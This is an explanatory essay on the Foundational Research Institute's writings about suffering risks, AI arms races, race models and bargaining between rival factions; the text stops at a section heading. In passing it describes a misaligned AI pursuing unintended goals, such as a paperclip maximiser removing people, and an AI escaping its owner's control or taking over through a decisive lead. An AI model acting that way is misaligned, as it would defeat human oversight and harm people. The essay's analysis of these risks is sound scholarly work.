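# Early Foundational Research Institute writings on AI arms races, conflict and worst-case outcomes

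## What was the Foundational Research Institute, and what did it write?

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small research group that studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future, especially suffering that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. Volunteers started it in July 2013. For most of its life it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity with Swiss roots in the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In March 2020 it became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works in London today. Between 2011 and 2018 its authors wrote about races to build AI, bargaining between groups with opposed values, and futures they considered worse than human extinction. Much of the literature on AI risk at that time dealt instead with how to control one very powerful system.

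### From volunteer project to London charity

Brian Tomasik, a software engineer at Microsoft, had been publishing essays on utilitarianism and suffering on his website since 2006. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to find a name for a new organisation that would research future suffering. The institute was founded that month, and in October he left Microsoft to do research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's team page lists two other co-founders: Jonas Vollmer, who later led the group, and the moral psychologist Lucius Caviola, who also co-founded EAF. Tomasik writes in an account of his career that he raised the institute's entire budget for 2015 and hired its first full-time employee.

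The institute's earliest recorded base was in Switzerland. The accounts on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page show no expenses for 2013, when everyone worked for free, and 28,422 US dollars for 2014. In 2015, two Swiss groups, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, carried out the institute's work. EAF grew out of these groups, so the Center's *About us* page slightly simplifies the history when it states that the organisation began as a project of EAF.

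The institute stayed small. For 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation, by then in Berlin, planned to spend 318,188 Swiss francs on FRI, a third of its total budget, and to employ the equivalent of five to nine full-time staff there. The foundation's other two main projects were fundraising and community building in the German-speaking countries. In a review a year later, it budgeted 925,000 dollars and twelve full-time equivalents for all its work, including research. It listed not having published a research agenda among its mistakes, and its staff passed on a complaint from outsiders that the institute's work was "often too long and broad". The complaint is fair to many of the texts. They are mostly long essays that survey a question and list considerations, and few were peer-reviewed.

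The Foundational Research Institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old brand was "confusing and grandiose" for a group of its size, and that British law protects the word "institute", which mattered because the staff had moved to London. The strategy had also shifted towards building a community of researchers around the worst risks from AI. The staff kept the word "suffering" out of the new name because they had found that academics associated it with direct charity or activism. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025.

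### The ideas behind the texts

The institute's authors started from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The strictest of these views count only suffering, while milder ones also count happiness but give it less weight. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), at least in the text as edited in August 2019, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor describe the difference as an exchange rate: the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. If a future would contain happiness *H* and suffering *S*, a person with exchange rate *r* will think it worth having when *H*/*S* is greater than *r*. If a future has ten times as much happiness as suffering, someone with a rate of 1 will welcome it and someone with a rate of 100 will think it worse than an empty universe, even though they agree on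 all the facts.

The institute was uneasy with the idea of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002 as an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor objected that this definition lumps extinction together with futures full of suffering, which they considered far worse. They called the risks of such futures suffering risks, or s-risks. They recommended that people with their values cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction rather than work against human survival. Althaus and Gloor themselves focused on what could go wrong if humanity survives.

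Misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI with the single aim of making as many paperclips as possible, which turns all the matter it can reach to that purpose and removes people who stand in the way. Most writers took the horror of the story to be human extinction. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, looked at what would come afterwards. A generally intelligent paperclip maximiser would also want to do science and run factories across many star systems, and some of the minds that it created or simulated along the way might suffer. (That passage, too, comes from a page that he last edited in 2019.)

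Two more terms describe who holds power. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or an AI that nobody can oppose. That agency may be good or bad. Tomasik took the term from Bostrom, who had argued that only a singleton could stop competition from replacing beings that care about leisure and friendship with beings that care only about winning. Tomasik added that human values would prevail only if the singleton kept its goals stable while it changed itself and its designers wanted something other than private gain. In a multipolar scenario, several AI systems or AI-backed actors hold power and none controls the rest.

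The last tool is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. When the game is played once, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore defect and earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

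Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that another round follows, and suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *p*) on average. A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is at least one half. Tomasik drew on tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs playing the repeated game. The programs that did best were "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect. Tomasik thought that rival value systems are also in a repeated game, because their supporters keep deciding where to put money and which policies to push. A contest to build the first all-powerful AI could be different, because if the winner takes everything for good,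 there is no later round in which to punish a defector.

### One winner or several

A central question of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for some years the standard book on the subject, was whether the contest would end that way. Most readers took from it the view that a machine will at some point become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and that each improvement will make the next one easier. On this view, if the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it takes days or weeks, the leading project will finish before its nearest rival has begun. It will then have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. The system, or the people who control it, can use that lead to form a singleton, whose goals then determine what happens to everyone. Nearly everything therefore depends on giving the first system the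 right goals.

The argument depends on how long the climb takes compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the climb took several years and rivals were a few months behind, no project would gain such a lead, and a number of systems would advance together. Bostrom gave a whole chapter to these multipolar outcomes, asking what would happen to wages and welfare in an economy of digital minds and whether a singleton might still form later, though readers remembered the single-winner scenario better.

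The institute's own writing also reflected this view. Tomasik (2013), in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, wrote that "whoever builds the first AI can take over the world", and he thought a race between governments was dangerous largely for that reason. Althaus and Gloor considered a single misaligned system that colonises space, but also an AI-based economy that has drifted away from human interests, and factions that threaten one another.

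### The texts and their dates

Tomasik wrote nearly all of the early essays, the oldest of which predates the institute by a year and a half. Other authors joined later. Kaj Sotala was at FRI when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, named him a recipient in its first round of AI safety grants in July 2015. Gloor, whom the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* credits with helping to coin the term s-risks, developed the idea of safeguards against the worst failures of AI. Max Daniel presented s-risks to a wider public, Caspar Oesterheld worked on decision theory at the institute from 2016 to 2018, and Tobias Baumann wrote about ways to make threats harmless.

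The table lists the main texts. Tomasik's dates are those he gave himself, and Timelines supplies the first dates for Daniel, Oesterheld and Baumann.

| Author | Text | First version | Last known edit | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* | December 2011 | 2 July 2019 | Space colonisation will probably increase suffering, but its opponents should bargain with its supporters |
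| Tomasik | *Gains from Trade through Compromise* | 26 July 2013 | 18 February 2018 | Rivals with different values can both expect more from a deal than from a fight for everything |
| Tomasik | *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* | 23 October 2013 | 21 December 2015 | Social and philosophical progress should come before powerful technology |
| Tomasik | *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* | 5 December 2013 | 29 February 2016 | Governments may build general AI first, and hostility between them would make the result worse |
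| Gloor | *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* | 2016 | unknown | Safeguards for the case that an attempt to align an AI fails |
| Althaus and Gloor | *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* | September 2016 | August 2019 | S-risks are neglected and deserve priority on many moral views |
| Daniel | *S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* | June 2017 | unknown | Conference talk, with notes, that introduces s-risks |
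| Oesterheld | *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* | 10 August 2017 | 29 January 2018 (date on the page) | Reasons to cooperate with distant agents who reason in a similar way |
| Sotala and Gloor | *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* | 2017 | journal article | How a superintelligent AI could produce such suffering or prevent it |
| Baumann | *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* | 20 February 2018 | unknown | An extra, harmless goal that draws threats away from what an AI's makers value |

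The fourth column matters as much as the third. To credit the institute with foresight, readers have to know what its authors had written by a given date, and the pages now online have changed since then. Tomasik revised constantly. In *History of this website*, he says of his own site, Reducing Suffering, that he "may make many small edits in a day". His arms-race essay is dated 5 December 2013, but the copy on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site discusses the fourteenth chapter of *Superintelligence*, which came out the following year. He must have added that passage later, or at least rewritten it. Since he last edited the essay in February 2016, all of it is safe evidence of what he thought by then, but weaker evidence of what he thought in 2013.

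His essay on astronomical suffering is harder to use because he revised it repeatedly. He wrote it in 2011, reworked it heavily in 2012 and 2013, and edited it again in July 2019. In one sentence he credits an idea to Oesterheld, who joined the institute in 2016, so that sentence was probably added later. Althaus and Gloor cite the essay as a 2013 work.

The stated dates also don't cover every change. Althaus and Gloor's text is marked as last edited in August 2019, but it describes the Center on Long-Term Risk, a name not used publicly before March 2020, as the only organisation with s-risks as its main focus. The old name may just have been replaced automatically, but someone still altered the page after the last date on it, and a reader cannot tell from the page alone what else changed.

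Older copies of several of the texts exist. The Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, holds copies of the institute's site from 21 April 2014 onwards, though the copy from a given day may not include every essay. The original discussion of the arms-race essay is also available on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI. Tomasik's essay on astronomical suffering has a PDF version and a Spanish translation, either of which may preserve earlier wording. A June 2017 video of Daniel's talk in Boston records what he told the audience, even if his notes were edited later.

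## Why did it expect an AI arms race, and how has that forecast held up?

Tomasik made the institute's case about racing in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, which he posted on LessWrong in December 2013. The Center on Long-Term Risk's copy links to that post, which already contains the forecast that governments would take over AI development, the example of a race between the United States and China, the main remedies, and the worry that talking about a race might start one. The passages on robots and the history of arms control were in place by his last edit in February 2016, but they can't be securely dated any earlier.

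Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong had already written about arms control and AI in 2009. In 2011, Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), warned that the powers most optimistic or most cavalier about the danger would tend to take the lead. Tomasik applied the idea to charitable giving, arguing that if hostility between states makes AI more dangerous, charities that improve international relations may do more good than they appear to.

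### From private labs to hostile governments

Tomasik's argument starts from national security, because he thought no competent military would leave AI in private hands indefinitely. "At some point the US military would confiscate the project from Google or Facebook", he wrote (the LessWrong post names Goldman Sachs instead of Facebook). He conceded that the US government is mostly slow and clumsy with computers, but cited as exceptions the National Security Agency, the military research agency DARPA, the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In the 2016 text he also cited Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expected governments to commit more resources than any private company once they took superhuman AI seriously.

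Tomasik wrote that a project might stay private if the AI improved itself so quickly that nobody anticipated it, or if the developers hid or moved to a country that would protect them. He still thought it "reasonably likely" that governments would end up in control or at least work closely with Google.

Readers on LessWrong were less sure. One doubted that the best engineers would leave Google to do harm for the government, even for a third more pay. Another thought governments might overlook AI until it was too late, since most were still only beginning to notice the internet. A reply in the thread argued more convincingly, on Tomasik's side, that it hardly matters who builds software more cheaply if the state can forbid private development, as it forbids private sales of advanced weapons.

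Once governments are in charge, they can misunderstand the danger or use AI for totalitarian ends, and Tomasik expected international hostility to make both problems worse. A state that feels threatened will take risks to get a weapon first. It may also give the AI narrower goals. His example was coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Tomasik doubted that Americans in a cold war would agree to count Chinese wishes. A faithful version might come to include them anyway, because the process would make the Americans more enlightened. He thought this less likely with a cruder method, such as a national vote on the AI's values.

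### The remedies and the doubts about them

The Center on Long-Term Risk's copy lists remedies familiar from work on preventing war: stronger international institutions, better treaties and ways to verify them, trade, democracy, research on what causes arms races, and eventually some form of global governance. Tomasik also wanted less nationalism, arguing that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, they would have no reason to race. Almost nothing on the list is specific to AI. He suspected that technical research like MIRI's would do more good per dollar, and he recommended international cooperation mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI.

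He wasn't confident that any of it would work. Ted Greenwood, a scholar of arms control, had reviewed the nuclear agreements in 1986 and found none that stopped a technical advance the United States wanted and was able to make while the agreement lasted. Limits on multiple-warhead missiles may have held back the Soviet Union. Greenwood later considered the treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it ended one use of a known technology and did not restrict development. The legal scholar John McGinnis had argued in 2010 that no international institution could verify a ban on AI-driven weapons.

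Greenwood's test is severe because a treaty earns no credit if a state signs only after losing interest in a weapon, even though the treaty may still stop that state from changing its mind. In his passage on nanotechnology, Tomasik himself counted the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes and valued them as precedents. His best hope was a single world government with a monopoly on military development, but he also advised people to prepare for arms control among existing states.

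The LessWrong readers worried most about verifying an agreement. One pointed out that inspectors might have to find a few programmers in a few rooms. James Miller, who wrote *Singularity Rising*, a book on the future of AI, posted an imagined speech in which a US president rejects mutual monitoring because each side would display a fake programme and run the real one in secret. Both objections assume that advanced AI is cheap to build and easy to hide. Leading systems now depend on very large data centres, which spies can find and missiles can hit, so an agreement would be easier to check than those readers supposed. This advantage may not last, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms, better hardware and distributed computing will eventually make the big data centres unnecessary.

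### How the race model works

Tomasik relied on a technical report published two months before his post to support the claim that racing makes people careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

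A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who succeeds, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is large, the skill gaps between teams are usually bigger than anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

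Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose the same safety level *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so it gains ε*s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss at *s* = 1/2, where neither team has a reason to change its safety level. The world then faces a 50 per cent chance of disaster, although either team on its own would have chosen complete safety. For *n* teams, the equilibrium is *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

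Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and uses safety *s*, so the follower can overtake only by using safety below *s* − Δ. The follower's expected payoff is just under *s* − Δ if it overtakes and (1 − *e*)*s* if it stays behind. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once *s* falls to Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that safety level. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead therefore runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. When the teams are almost equal in capability, they take hardly any precautions.

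In a middle case, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams at full enmity, each sets its safety at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. The table shows the chance of disaster for a few settings, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight of skill µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
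|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk always falls when there is less enmity or when skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own strength and skill matters a great deal. In that case, at µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because a disaster requires a weak winner and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's strength, including their own, which surprised the three authors.

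The model supports much of Tomasik's list. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The model gives less support to verification, since inspectors would tell each side how far the other had got. But it leaves out agreements between teams, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement needs. The model also lets each team choose only once and gives no prize for second place. *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, called it unclear how well such a simple model matched a real race that mixes competition between firms with state research.

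### Whether secrecy slows a race or speeds it up

Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that racing teams would keep their insights about controlling AI to themselves. Tomasik objected that they would also withhold insights about making AI more capable. Secrecy would then reduce safety but also slow AI development, so its net effect was unclear.

The objection is a good one as far as it goes. If secrecy slowed safety and capability research in the same proportion, each new level of capability would arrive later but with the same knowledge of safety, and laws and institutions would have more time to adjust. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if secrecy hinders safety research more than capability research. It might, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, fierce competition draws people and computing power away from safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)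 raises the related worry that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that the secrecy that comes with racing would hamper public debate.

A recent economic model suggests that Tomasik overlooked one effect of secrecy, which can slow the spread of ideas and still speed up the race by creating a lead worth competing for. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Speed would no longer help a company win the prize, and each would bear all of the risk that its research added, so they would slow to the pace they would have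 chosen together. With three companies, the most dangerous stretch of development would last 69 months instead of the 18 it takes when they race, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent.

The figures deserve little weight, because the 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan tuned the model so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. Complete and immediate publication is also unrealistic. Companies publish late and hold things back, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

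Later work has also narrowed the 2013 finding that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the rule that the highest score always wins. Instead, a state with score *k*₁ beats a state with score *k*₂ with probability exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so two states that can see they are close have less reason to do it. Below a certain value of *m* (about 6 in the case the paper plots), it is safer for both states' strengths to be public than for each state to know only its own. Knowing neither strength is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

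Learning more about a rival's capabilities can slow an arms race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learnt that the Soviets had only 4 such missiles, while it had 40. Better information might have prevented that rush. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Washington that the Soviets were ahead, and a neglected US satellite programme became urgent. How a state reacts also depends on its strength and hostility. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that a state which is behind will hold off from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is weak or only moderately hostile.

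The gap between the systems that companies have released and the ones they keep in-house probably matters most for AI today. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this gap in its race as a delay. According to Gan, a 2026 model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh shows that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. So the 2013 result applies to a race in which even the smallest lead decides the winner and no agreement can restrain the competitors, which makes it a poor argument against inspections under a treaty.

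### Could talking about a race start one?

Tomasik worried about another kind of dangerous information, the idea of an AI race itself. A friend had told him that governments might start racing earlier if they heard about it, which would leave less time to prepare. Tomasik quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. The cadets and staff thought the United States would not block dangerous AI, because a foreign power would then build it first, and the government would consider Chinese AI far riskier than its own.

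He also recalled the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can publish something, whoever is most optimistic about publishing it in effect decides for everyone. He had therefore asked others in two private conversations before he posted. His fallback was to promote international cooperation without mentioning AI.

He judged the risk small. Films had already spread the idea of super-powerful AI, he wrote, and governments cannot design inspections for a technology they have never considered. He added that a country would lose little by negotiating early, while most research was public and strong AI was still decades away. That last argument held only while those conditions lasted. By 2024 the leading companies were keeping much of their work to themselves, and that year a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project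 to acquire human-level AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that such talk could turn the race into a self-fulfilling prophecy. The friend's concern was reasonable, though it would be far-fetched to blame a LessWrong post for this.

### The assumption about the first AI

The whole essay depends on the claim that the first AI's builder can take over the world, but the 2013 post contains no argument for it. One LessWrong reader quoted the claim and asked for a citation. Similarly, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winning team ever switches on an AI.

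Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that winning an AI race would let a country dominate its rivals. A very advanced system might dominate a world with only today's AI but not a rival one step behind, so victory may require a long lead. Such a lead is hard to keep because competitors can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, and spies can steal the model itself. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would keep out the best-resourced states. A state about to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An AI that rapidly improved itself might produce the necessary lead, but it would also be more likely to escape its owner's control, in which case no country would be dominant.

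None of this is conclusive, as they admit. Security may improve, and nobody knows how fast self-improvement would go. Gan's model at least shows how much this matters. In its standard setting, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, but it would fall to 49 per cent if a head start counted for half as much and rise to 81 per cent if it counted for twice as much. A race without a decisive prize is slower and safer, but it is still a race, so Tomasik's case for cooperation doesn't depend on his most dramatic premise.

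### The forecasts against events

The US military has not confiscated anyone's AI, but Tomasik set no date, so his forecast could still come true. His weaker version, in which governments work closely with companies like Google, is closer to what has happened. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. They signed as heads of companies, and the accord is a loose arrangement compared with the Manhattan Project.

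Tomasik named the right pair of countries, the United States and China, as Chalmers's cadets had done before him. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. It is less clear whether the two states are really racing. In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that they were not, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was in such a race. Talk of a race can do damage even if there isn't one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records that critics of AI regulation, among them the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Tomasik had expected fear of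 a rival to weaken safety in this way, but inside government projects.

The race that arrived is closest to the one Tomasik hoped to avoid and thought less likely, a race among private companies. He wrote that a contest between governments could easily be preferable to a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, among whom coordination might be impossible. The reasoning in the LessWrong thread is that two states can make treaties and punish cheating over many rounds, while a crowd of companies cannot. Gan's figures also show the risk of catastrophe rising with the number of companies, from 53 per cent for two to 75 for three and 81 for four. If one of three companies slows on its own to the pace that would be best for all three together, it achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule at that pace would bring. Gan also reports the industry's objection that a company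 that slows its research may lose its commercial lead to a rival, and cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI Futures Project as sources.

Tomasik was most clearly wrong about robots, though he made the forecast cautiously. He called them "a reasonable candidate" for where general intelligence would first emerge, because a robot needs clear goals and has to act effectively in the world, while Google's search and Facebook's image recognition needed general intelligence less. The most general systems turned out to be language models, which learn mainly from text. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the slow progress of robotics as a reason to doubt that an AI lead would quickly become military dominance. Tomasik was right about an arms race in drones and autonomous weapons, but he described it as already under way to some degree.

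He also thought that governments, once they recognised the problem, "may be able to" impose moratoria on private development. The US government has recognised it and has imposed none. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast a company can go. In Gan's model such an accord doesn't slow the race. If audits pushed every company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the companies would use part of the added safety to race harder. The same safety effort under a common speed limit would bring the risk down to 4 per cent. The forecast is hard to refute because it says only that governments "may be able to" act, so it earns little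 credit either way.

### Should a country race?

People who want their country to keep a lead in AI start from nearly the same premises as Tomasik but give the opposite advice. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world would be at stake. An authoritarian state with a decisive lead in AI could end free elections and human rights anywhere it chose, perhaps permanently. If AI can also cure diseases and make everyone richer, slowing it down would delay those benefits. Researchers may also need powerful systems, both to study and to use as assistants, to learn how to control them, so a slowdown in AI would slow safety research too. On this view, a democracy that holds back alone loses its lead without becoming safer.

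Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer in terms of national self-interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, mainly because aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its makers intend, would remove only one of the dangers. Someone could still misuse it to seize power, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, and AI that helps to locate nuclear submarines could undermine deterrence. Racing also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI in their safety work, and safety tests have little value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when the results call for it.

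Next they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not achieve dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance, because racing still never does worse than holding back. With their final numbers, a country gets 3 against a peaceful rival whether or not it races. Against a rival who races, it gets 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back.

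The argument therefore depends on the further claim that racing provokes the other side. Suppose the rival will race with probability *q* if we hold back and with probability *p* if we race. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 3 − 2*p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is more than one and a half times *q*. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival will race anyway, restraint is better only if our racing would raise that chance above 60 per cent. If the chance is already above two thirds, restraint cannot be the better choice. The payoff numbers are meant as a ranking, so these thresholds are only illustrative. But the disagreement depends largely on how much each country's decision depends on the other's, and the evidence about China bears directly on this.

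One proposal for shifting those odds is for rivals to threaten to sabotage any project that tries to build superintelligent AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this seriously but expect such deterrence to be temporary and possibly unstable, since a state that could no longer sabotage a well-defended project might turn to missiles. They put more trust in agreements with inspections and penalties for cheating.

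Others deny that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind an American race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligent AI would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of everyone losing control of the AI. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning and races only because it doubts the other will hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and calculates how large the losses must be before pausing is in a state's own interest.

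The difference matters for policy because each side in a prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty to keep it cooperating, while in a trust dilemma reliable assurance that the other side will cooperate is enough. Much of Tomasik's list (verification, contact, weaker nationalism) consists of ways to provide that assurance. Someone replying in the 2013 thread had already suggested that side payments and a more international outlook could change the payoffs enough that the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

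## Why did it think rival factions should bargain instead of fight?

Two sides that agree to stop racing still disagree about what a powerful AI should do. A few months before his arms-race essay, Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values can usually expect to gain more by dividing control of the future than by fighting for all of it.

He was partly describing his own position. He had serious doubts about space colonisation but was willing to let its supporters go ahead because they cared about it deeply, and he hoped that in return they would consider safeguards against future suffering. Such a deal only requires that each party get more of what it wants than it could expect from a fight, even if neither respects the other's goals.

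### The ecologists and the animal welfarists

In Tomasik's main example, two factions are racing to control the first general AI, and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. The sides are equally strong, so if they fight, each has an even chance of getting an outcome it values at 100 or one it values at 0, which gives fighting an expected value of 50 for each.

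Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guessed that the ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as complete victory. Each side would have 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

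The deal works because the ecologists care more about diversity and majestic animals than about the number of termites, so they lose little from their first concessions and more from later ones. Tomasik drew this as a curve of the best outcomes available, where the ecologists can get 100 − *w*²/100 if the welfarists get *w*. Raising *w* from 0 to 10 takes 1 point from the ecologists, while raising it from 80 to 90 takes 17. If the factions fight, a side with probability *p* of winning expects 100*p* and its rival expects 100(1 − *p*), so the expected outcomes lie on a straight line. The curve is above that line except at its ends, and economists call this a concave frontier. At the point on the curve where both sides do equally well, each gets about 62.

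If the two sets of values are completely incompatible, the gain from compromise disappears. Tomasik's example is an AI that wants only paperclips against one that wants only staples. If the paperclip maximiser has a two-thirds chance of winning, it is indifferent between fighting and a guaranteed two thirds of all resources. Both sides can gain from a deal if they need different things. Paperclip makers want planets rich in iron and carbon, while a faction that runs happy simulations wants stars for energy, so they can trade. Dislike of risk also makes a deal more attractive. Someone who only wants one immortal copy of herself needs a tiny share of the universe, and a deal can make it nearly certain that she gets it.

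### Why the strong get more

No side will accept less than it could expect from fighting, so the more powerful side gets a larger share. Tomasik disliked this but saw no way around it, and summed it up as "might makes right". To choose a division, he used a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they could expect from fighting. On his curve, if each side is equally likely to win, the rule gives the welfarists about 61 points and the ecologists 63. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, they get about 88 and the welfarists 34. The weaker side gains more from the deal (14 points against 8) but still gets much less overall.

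Other rules give different divisions. Any division that both sides prefer to fighting can be stable, because a side that demands more will make the deal fail. Two factions can therefore agree that they should compromise but still disagree about the terms.

The link with power also affects when a faction should settle. Tomasik thought the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering would grow, so he didn't want it to give up its claims early for small concessions. He compared it to a start-up deciding whether to sell, but cited Groupon as a warning against holding out, since it turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. He did not explore what this means for the other side. If a faction is likely to become stronger, its rival has good reason to settle now, and perhaps also to attack.

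### When fighting looks better, or a deal can't hold

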